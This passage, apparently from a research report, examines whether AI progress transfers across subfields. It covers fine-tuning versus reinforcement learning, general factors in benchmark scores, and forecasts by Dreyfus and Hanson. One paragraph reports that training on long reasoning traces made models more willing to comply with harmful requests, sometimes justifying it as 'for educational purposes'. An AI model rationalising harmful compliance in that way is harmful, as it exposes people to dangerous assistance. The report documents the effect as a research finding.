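Later experiments suggest that the harm from fine-tuning was partly due to how the team did it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

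Ren and colleagues also trained the model on Countdown, a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. This raised its score on contest mathematics from 14.7% to 41.7% and on coding from 37.5% to 43.8%. Training on real mathematics problems with short solutions raised the scores only to 17.0% and 40.3%. The habits in the long Countdown solutions, such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails, seem to carry over more than the mathematics does. Weaker models given the same data mostly learned to write longer answers.

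The amount of data matters too. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning trains on one solution. In the paper's experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general tests from 33.8 to 43.8, more than fine-tuning on one solution per problem did. Fine-tuning on as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, did about as well. Fine-tuning on a suitable mixture of solutions from two models did better. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had also argued that fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning with the right data.

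Training a model on one task doesn't always make it better at others. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), fine-tuning on 100,000 correct proofs taught a model the task but didn't help with other reasoning. Reinforcement learning did help, but only when the rewards depended on correct answers. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that a model trained only on mathematics kept its other skills better under reinforcement learning, but gained little outside mathematics.

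Some of these gains and losses may have nothing to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score roughly 10%, Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2% and one of their fine-tuned versions scored 1.1%. A model can hardly score that far below guessing unless it often fails to answer in the required form. The 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions, probably has the same cause. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) explicitly reports this problem. Its base model solved only 13% of a set of mathematics problems, largely because it ignored the answer template. Fine-tuning on a different task raised the score to 55%, but part of that gain came from learning the template. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%.

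The models that Huan, Ren and Hou trained were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Leading commercial models are probably much larger, and size could well change the comparison. In *LUMOS* (2026), reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning narrowed substantially at 32 billion parameters.

### Six kinds of reasoning

Studies that train models only on mathematics can't show whether gains from training on other subjects transfer equally well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, covered mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it). They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested them on all six.

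The models got better at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects. They improved much less on logic, simulation and table problems unless they were trained on the same kind of problem. The pattern was similar for both model sizes. Even in mathematics and coding, training on other subjects raised scores much more on the easier tests than on contest mathematics and harder programming.

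Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in their original training data, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings this knowledge out. Logic puzzles are rarer in that data, so they suggest the model has to learn something new to improve at them. This fits earlier studies they cite, in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. If so, a gain in mathematics after training on another subject is weak evidence that the subject taught useful skills, because nearly any training seems to help. The explanation is still a hypothesis, as the team did not measure how much of each subject the models had seen.

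The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six subjects, scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Three other models built on the same base but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. Zebra puzzles require only deduction, so the three models' training seems to have transferred poorly. However, the test gives partial credit, so scores that close to zero may again mean that the models answered in the wrong form.

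Transfer can also be one-way in language models. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model grading the replies, did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as models trained on mathematics. Training with an automatic answer checker, however, improved open-ended replies only up to a point, regardless of the prompts.

Developers can exploit such differences. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a training schedule that favours subjects expected to help the others. The schedule raised two small models' average scores across 14 tests by 1.6 to 2.8 points, which suggests that choosing the right subjects to train on helps modestly.

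### When training on one task harms another

A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so changing them for one task can make it worse at another. In these experiments, the harm often depended on the training data. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on a popular set of mathematics problems with lower-quality solutions, its coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Even its score on standard mathematics problems fell by three points.

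Training data that improves one skill can also weaken another. Cheng and colleagues compared training on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty with training mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored about six points higher on contests, but it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It also did worse on one test with tables and better on another.

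In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on long worked solutions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Training on solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. The same reasoning habits that improved coding and science may therefore have weakened the models' refusals.

If developers focus heavily on one subject, progress in another could slow or reverse, contrary to the expectation that subfields speed up and slow down together. But mixing the training data seems to prevent much of the harm. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six subjects, it generally matched or beat models trained on a single subject.

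### Transfer in a model and progress in research

Even if mathematics training improves coding, a stall in mathematics need not slow coding down, because a model can learn from a subject that has stopped advancing. Training on Countdown improved coding and science, even though Countdown isn't a frontier of research and an ordinary computer program can solve it by trying combinations. If the best mathematics scores stopped rising, developers would still have the problems and solutions they use now. They would lose only whatever extra help better mathematical systems might have provided, such as better solutions to learn from.

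A method developed for one subject can also help with another, even when training on the first subject does not. The training method GRPO first appeared in a 2024 paper about a language model for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues then used it to train models on logic puzzles and tables, with good results, even though training on mathematics problems had done little for either. If no one had developed GRPO for mathematics, work on tables might have gone more slowly. Measuring how much training on mathematics improves performance on tables would not reveal this connection.

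The ImageNet studies come closer to measuring the effect of research progress, because they compare networks that researchers developed over several years. Kornblith and colleagues tested designs without their trained weights, which better isolates the effect of design, and found a strong link with ImageNet accuracy only on the larger datasets. Fang and colleagues kept the trained weights, so their results combine the effects of better designs and better features. Taken at face value, their fitted lines imply that ten fewer points of progress on ImageNet would have meant about three fewer points on the protein images, one fewer on the camera traps, and at most half a point fewer on the other four datasets.

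## Do benchmark scores in different subfields move together?

Training experiments show what a model gains from extra practice on one subject, but not whether released models tend to be good at everything or only at some things. Researchers study that by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, and they usually find that models that do well in one subject also do well in others. It is much less clear whether progress in different subjects speeds up and slows down at the same time, which a forecaster needs to know.

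### How researchers extract a general factor

The method comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. Studies of AI replace people with models and mental tests with benchmarks. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks.

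A common way to find it is principal component analysis. The researcher first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. A program then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first principal component. Its variance, divided by the total, is the share of variance it explains.

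If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are all equal, at 1/√K. The weighted sum then has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, so its share of the total is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.71, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%, of the variance in their standardized scores. This share is mostly another way of stating the average correlation, so the two figures are not separate pieces of evidence.

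The first component can explain a large share of the variance even when correlations are weak, especially with few benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.3, it explains 65% of the variance in two benchmarks but only 36% in twelve. With five unrelated benchmarks, it would still explain 20%, and more in a small sample of models, where some scores correlate by chance. To account for this, researchers shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, which removes any real correlation. They accept a component only if it explains more variance than 95% of those from the shuffled scores.

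Even a very large first component doesn't show why the scores are correlated. The models might share an underlying ability, learn from much the same web text, or differ mainly in how much their developers spent on them.

### One number for every model

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Zhu's summary in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives the average correlation between tests as 0.73. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of about 0.6. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what they had measured, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

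Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and built a scale that assumes one number is enough to describe a model. Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have models in common, two models' ratings can be compared even if they never took the same test.

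By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 2 and difficulties 2 units below, equal to, and 2 units above the capability of today's best model. After a year at that rate, the best score rises from 98.2% to 99.4% on the easy benchmark, from 50% to 75% on the middle one, and from 1.8% to 5.2% on the hard one. The easy and hard benchmarks look nearly flat, even though AI in this example has only one ability, which improves steadily. A flat benchmark is therefore weak evidence that its subject has fallen behind the rest.

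The predictions fit well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation. Capability ratings also predicted METR's time horizons for software tasks better than most individual benchmarks did. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension of capability for simplicity, and they concede that it can't fully describe what models can do.

The prediction errors suggest that a single number may hide differences between coding and vision. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern may point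 to a second dimension, with coding at one end and vision at the other. If that dimension is real, a developer could make rapid progress in coding without matching it in vision.

### How much of the factor is just progress?

Models from 2025 are better than models from 2023 at almost everything, so any table of scores that covers several years will contain high correlations between subfields. A shared upward trend is enough to produce such a correlation, even between unrelated quantities such as mathematics scores and the world's solar capacity.

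Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate this shared trend from other similarities between models. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming exercises (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). On these five, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for human mental tests.

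Krakauer then detrended the scores. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. A model that scored 70% when the line predicted 60% for its release date got a value of +10 percentage points. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After detrending, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and the average correlation was 0.71.

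He compares that 0.71 with an average of 0.82 before detrending, but he gives the same 0.82 for a wider set of eight benchmarks. If the first component explains 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, their average correlation should be about 0.87, so the shared trend seems to have raised the correlations somewhat more than his comparison suggests. Still, a model that scores unusually well for its date in one of these subjects usually scores well for its date in the others. A correlation of 0.71 means one score accounts for about half of the variation in another.

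The strength of the factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the first component explained only 62% of the variance, before any detrending. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval was just 0.04. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so these values are uncertain, but they show that adding one benchmark can substantially change a figure like 90%.

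### Did the general factor shrink?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to his results when he analysed each period separately. The table shows his results for four benchmarks, excluding GPQA. The last column shows the share that shuffled scores reach or exceed one time in twenty.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Share reached by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
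| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first used much the same method, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. Some built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and others tuned their models for coding or tool use. If he is right, subjects that once improved together have started to improve at different rates, and a stall in one is now weaker evidence about the others.

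The final 64% can't support that conclusion because it is based on four models. Unrelated benchmarks reach 64% one time in twenty even with seven models, and would more often with four. Krakauer presents the value as descriptive and says he can't confirm a second factor statistically.

The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still uncertain. On all five benchmarks, the drop was from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. When a correlation between two benchmarks is 0.9 across seven models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.99.

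Saturation could also produce a drop without any specialisation. If all the leading models score between 88% and 92% on a test, the differences between them are largely luck and don't predict differences on another test. Several of these benchmarks were becoming easy for the best models by 2024. When Krakauer kept the earlier models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, which preserves a wide range of ability, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%.

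He also claims that the models show trade-offs, with better performance in one skill coming at the expense of another. His evidence is that after he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because it removes each model's overall level, so a model left above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. For K equally correlated benchmarks, the remaining correlations are all −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five, so an average of −0.24 is to be expected even without trade-offs.

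Individual pairs are more informative, because some differ a lot from −0.25. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school mathematics and programming, at 0.53. School mathematics and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80. Krakauer interprets the first two pairs as a reasoning group and a group of more routine, step-by-step tasks. If that grouping holds up with more models, subfields are a poor guide to which scores move together, since the two mathematics benchmarks belong to different groups.

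### How many dimensions are there?

One study that Zhu cites found three factors in 27 tasks, and another found eight in 44 benchmarks. The number of factors depends on both the data and the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

Zhu studied whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that ordinary tests miss. Zhu used scores from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, covering 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Each configuration was a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", including GDPval, which is based on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line.

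The first principal component explained 79% of the variance. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found that the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu had also predicted that the adjustment would lower the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks by at least 15 points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. The 0.1-point miss is much smaller than the uncertainty in the drop, which has an interval from −5 to +33 points.

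A second test gave a slightly different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, so a single number captures most of the differences between these models. A version with three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic tasks. The advantage is small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

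In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks to study what affects the general part of a score and what affects the rest. In their preferred statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark.

Model size affected scores mostly through the general factor. A model with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on that factor. The effect was 0.52 on the part specific to MMLU-Pro and close to zero on the other five specific parts. (The paper's text gives a small negative effect for MuSR, a reasoning test, but its results table gives a small positive one.) By contrast, models tuned to follow instructions in a chat scored 1.82 units higher on the part specific to an instruction-following test and 1.03 lower on the part specific to MuSR.

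These comparisons are between existing models, many of which are modified copies of one another, so they don't prove that tuning caused the differences. But they suggest that how closely scores in different subjects move together depends on the source of progress. If developers stopped making models larger, progress on all six benchmarks would probably slow. If they ran out of good examples for one kind of tuning, progress might slow on only one benchmark, and scores on another might even improve.

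Hardy and colleagues also found that benchmark labels explain only part of the leftover structure. Their more flexible statistical models still fitted well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A benchmark called "science" or "reasoning" doesn't necessarily measure a skill that the other benchmarks don't.

### Some subjects predict others better than the reverse

Correlation is symmetric, so if coding scores predict mathematics scores, mathematics scores predict coding scores equally well. Predictions that also use other information can be more accurate in one direction than the other.

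*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts, the full records of how models solved problems, only from correct solutions to fairly easy problems, so the scores could not show which model was more capable. A language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how well each model would do on harder problems. They also calculated a baseline by assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

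Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did. The reverse did not hold. Mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability worse than the baseline did, with an average squared error of 2.52 compared with 2.14. The error for coding transcripts was 0.14.

This doesn't mean that mathematics depends on coding. Coding and cybersecurity tasks involve many steps and tool calls, so their transcripts may simply give a judge more evidence. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the format. The comparison also covers only 16 new models.

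Another result from the study is more worrying for anyone who relies on past correlations. When the judges used models from late 2024 as a reference, they badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for other new models. The relationship held for one generation of models but broke down when developers introduced a new method, which is when a forecaster would most want to rely on it.

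### Comparing models isn't comparing years

All of these studies compare models with one another. Such comparisons can give a high correlation even if two subjects never improve in the same year, as in the invented scores for translation and geometry. Detrending doesn't solve this, because it removes the average pace of progress but leaves differences between models mixed with differences between good and bad periods.

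Suppose a model's detrended score in each subject is the sum of two parts. One depends on the model's size and is the same for every subject. The other depends on how good a year that subject had, which is independent of how other subjects did. If size accounts for 71% of the variance and the year for 29%, the correlation between any two subjects is 0.71. That matches Krakauer's average, yet in this example a slow year for mathematics doesn't help predict whether coding will have one.

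The correlation could also be 0.71 if all subjects shared their good and bad years and models differed from one another in unrelated ways. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether slowdowns spread between subjects. Krakauer's complete data also run only from 2023 to 2025, too short a period to contain many slow years.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) analyses a more general version of this mistake. People often combine several sound findings to support a conclusion without checking that each one establishes the conditions under which the next one holds. Suppose one study shows that an AI system answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents, and another shows that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in AI drafts. These findings don't show that reviewed drafts are reliable, because neither measures how often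 the system finds the relevant documents. If it misses an important case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the final drafts will still be seriously wrong.

Reynolds proposes comparing two findings on five points: the object of study, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Forecasts based on general factors fail this check on the object and the outcome. A correlation study measures the scores of individual models, while a forecast about slowdowns concerns how much a subfield's frontier score rises in a year, so both can be correct without supporting each other.

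### What the benchmarks leave out

These studies mostly leave out the subfields that prompted the question, so their main results provide little evidence about segmentation, driving or robotics. Krakauer's core benchmarks and the six that Hardy and colleagues used are all text. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. Ho and colleagues include some visual tests, but their scale still describes models that answer questions.

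The gap is hard to fill because a correlation between levels requires scores from the same system on both benchmarks. SAM 3 can outline every school bus in a video, but neither it nor Tesla's driving software can answer questions in mathematics or graduate chemistry. Researchers could limit the comparison to general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, which the EPFL team tested on image segmentation. But specialist models set most of the segmentation records, so a correlation among general-purpose models would describe systems well behind the best in that subfield.

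A high correlation among text benchmarks is also less surprising than one between text and robotics benchmarks would be. Text models learn from similar data with similar methods, and their developers often report the same benchmarks. Robots need data about physical movement, and the web has less of that than text. A general factor that explains 77% of the variance in five written tests could explain far less in a set that included driving and folding laundry.

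### What a test over time would need

A direct test would compare rates of progress across subfields instead of score levels. It could also include the missing subfields, since the best segmentation model and the best mathematics model wouldn't have to be the same system.

Researchers would choose the subfields, including segmentation, driving and robotics, before looking at how fast each had advanced. Each subfield would need several benchmarks with valid problems and room for scores to rise. Researchers would then rerun old and new systems under the same conditions, because otherwise a change in testing software could look like progress in every subfield in the same year.

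The next step is to put gains on a common scale. One option is the odds of success. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, and so does a rise from 90% to 96.4%. Dividing the gain in log odds by the benchmark's slope gives the capability units that Ho and colleagues use. (A benchmark with faulty problems would need a lower maximum than 100%.)

The researchers would then subtract each subfield's average rate of progress from its rate in each period and correlate the differences across subfields. They should compare subfields in the same period, and also compare each subfield with the others in later periods, since new techniques took one to five years to spread between subfields in the past. Forecasters would benefit most from testing whether a recent slowdown in segmentation improves a prediction for, say, robotics that already uses robotics' own record. If it doesn't, the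 slowdown doesn't help them predict progress in robotics, even if the two subfields' scores are strongly correlated.

Testing whether scores in two subfields move together requires a long record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 periods, or more than 14 years of half-yearly results. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85 periods. Few benchmarks last that long before the best systems saturate them. Adding subfields would help somewhat. Ten subfields make 45 pairs, but all the pairs cover the same few years, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would.

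Measurement error also tends to make correlations between subfields' rates of progress look weaker than they are. Each rate is calculated from the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both. If half of the variation in measured gains in each subfield is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as about 0.3. A weak correlation would therefore not prove that subfields slow down independently.

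An easier check is to measure how much average progress across subfields varies from year to year. If subfields have good and bad years independently, most of the variation cancels out in the average. For K subfields whose rates of progress have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the average is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K times that of a single subfield, the same formula as for the first component's share. With ten subfields, the standard deviation of the average should be about 32% of a single subfield's if they are independent, and 74% if their correlation is 0.5. Epoch's index could be a starting point for text benchmarks, but driving and robotics would need comparable records.

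## How have forecasters argued from slow subfields to slow AI?

Forecasters have never had good records of progress across many subfields, so they have argued from the few they knew. Their observations were often accurate, but the weak point in their arguments was usually the assumption that connected a slow subfield to the rest of AI.

### Dreyfus and the four stalled subfields

In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each begun with quick successes and then stalled. Pattern recognition was also in trouble, and had never had easy early successes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led RAND's programme, attacked the report, according to Brey (2001).

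In game playing, a checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had hardly improved since 1956, when one at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board. A later chess program by Newell, Simon and a colleague lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In problem solving, a 1957 program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work on logic, but its successor ran into difficulties that Newell admitted were mostly unsolved. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had learned mainly how complicated language is. In pattern recognition, programs could read Morse code and hand-printed letters, but not pages in varied typefaces and layouts.

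Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All four subfields have stalled, three of them after a promising start.
2. Further progress in games, problem solving and translation requires better pattern recognition.
3. People recognise patterns in ways that no program on a digital computer can reproduce.
4. Tasks that need this ability must therefore wait for a different kind of computer.

He supported the third premise with an example from chess. A good player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece on the board, and only then works through possible moves. Programs could only work through moves, so they faced the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill later blamed for disappointments in several subfields.

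The first premise was sound, as Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The second was too strong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, although it could not recognise a face or read a page. Seymour Papert of MIT had already complained, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how a program might work as a reason to believe none could.

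Later chess programs partly supported Dreyfus's view. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, taught itself which positions and moves looked promising. It beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, which is closer to how Dreyfus thought people play. He had identified an ability that the programs of his time lacked, but he wrongly concluded that digital computers, which AlphaZero ran on, could never acquire it.

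### Hanson's survey of subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, tried not to rely on a single subfield. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that research on probability in AI, which he knew best, had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. Over the next five years, he put the same question to researchers he met. He asked them to judge each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they might define it by whatever had since succeeded.

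Hanson's extrapolation assumes that progress continues at the same speed. If a fraction f of the distance took 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years, and 20(1 − f)/f years remain. An answer of 5% means 380 years remain, 10% means 180, and 20% means 80. The table combines Hanson's notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and its last column applies the formula.

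| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Speed of progress | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
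| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Rising | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Falling | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Falling | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
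| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Rising | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Rising | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Rising | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts later calculated a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies the same figure, because it left 380 years to go and eight had passed by 2020.

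When surveys asked researchers directly for a date, they gave much earlier answers, typically expecting human-level AI in thirty or forty years, as Grace (2015) noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* Hanson trusts the subfield answers more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that people rely on simple theories when they think about something distant and abstract, but remember the obstacles when the problem is one they have struggled with for twenty years.

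He also points out that the direct answers are inconsistent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the combined forecast reached 50% at 122 years.

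Hanson believes that intelligence consists of many specialised tools. If so, it makes sense to average progress across many subfields, and success at chess or Go shows little about the other tools. He expects those tools to improve in many small steps, as locomotives did, with an occasional large jump.

For the same expected total time, AI is more likely to arrive early if it needs a few large breakthroughs than if it needs many small ones. Suppose AI needs one breakthrough that could come at any time and takes 200 years on average. The chance of getting it within 20 years is then about 10%. If AI instead needs 100 breakthroughs in succession, each taking two years on average, the expected total is still 200 years, but the chance of finishing within 20 is practically zero.

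But small steps don't have to come at a steady rate. A faster computer or a better training method can speed up hundreds of small improvements in many subfields at once. Hanson accepts that past experience is a guide only while researchers have similar problems, tools and incentives. His original post appeared in August 2012, weeks before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Researchers in one subfield after another then began to change their tools.

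### What does 10% of the way mean?

The answers on constraint satisfaction show how vague the question was. In this subfield, programs look for values that obey a set of rules, as in a school timetable. Faltings and Kautz both said that programs had already reached human level twenty years earlier. Rossi, who works on the closely related subject of constraint reasoning, said that they had come 10% of the way and were slowing down. Hanson's formula would put human level 180 years away based on Rossi's answer, although the other two said it had already been reached. Perhaps Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a timetable once somebody has written down the rules, while Rossi also meant working out what the rules should be.

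The choice of scale matters just as much, and nobody told Hanson's respondents which one to use. If a system starts with one-minute tasks and the length it can handle doubles every two years, it can do 32-minute tasks after ten years. If the goal is 1,024-minute tasks, it has come 3% of the way in minutes, and the formula gives another 320 years. But it is halfway there when progress is counted in doublings, and it will reach the goal in another ten years.

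Extending the survey's pace for centuries may also be physically impossible. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years that most respondents were judging. If "the same speed" includes that growth, 372 more years would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶, which is more than any physical computer could supply. Either progress will stop far short of human level, or the remaining 95% will take much less than nineteen times the effort of the first 5%.

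Hanson's choice of people drew criticism too. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a sample chosen without objective criteria.

### A larger survey

In the 2016 survey, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences similarly estimated how far their subfield had come since they entered it. The formula therefore uses each researcher's years in the subfield instead of 20. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports the results.

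| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Answered about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Answered about a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 |

(The last two groups add up to more than 107, so some answers apparently count twice or one of the numbers is wrong.)

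If progress had been steady and everyone had judged it correctly, newcomers' and veterans' estimates would have implied the same date. One explanation for the gap is that progress accelerated. Suppose a subfield covered 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years would report 10%, which implies another 180 years at the same rate. One who arrived for the last five would report about 8% of the distance that remained on arrival, which implies another 56 years. In the survey, 67% of respondents said that progress had sped up.

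AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate recent work. Alternatively, people may give a similar, modest percentage however long they have worked. An answer of 15% implies 28 more years if it comes from someone with five years' experience and 113 if it comes from someone with twenty, even if neither has thought hard about it. The 142-year figure comes from only eight people, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. General pessimism among veterans doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates researchers gave when asked directly.

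The difference between broad and narrow answers is also odd because the broad answers implied an earlier date. Machine learning as a whole presumably reaches human level only when every subfield has, so it should take at least as long as a typical subfield. The earlier date fits Hanson's view that people forget obstacles when they think in general terms. It would also make sense if the respondents who gave broad answers expected general methods to solve many of the narrower problems together.

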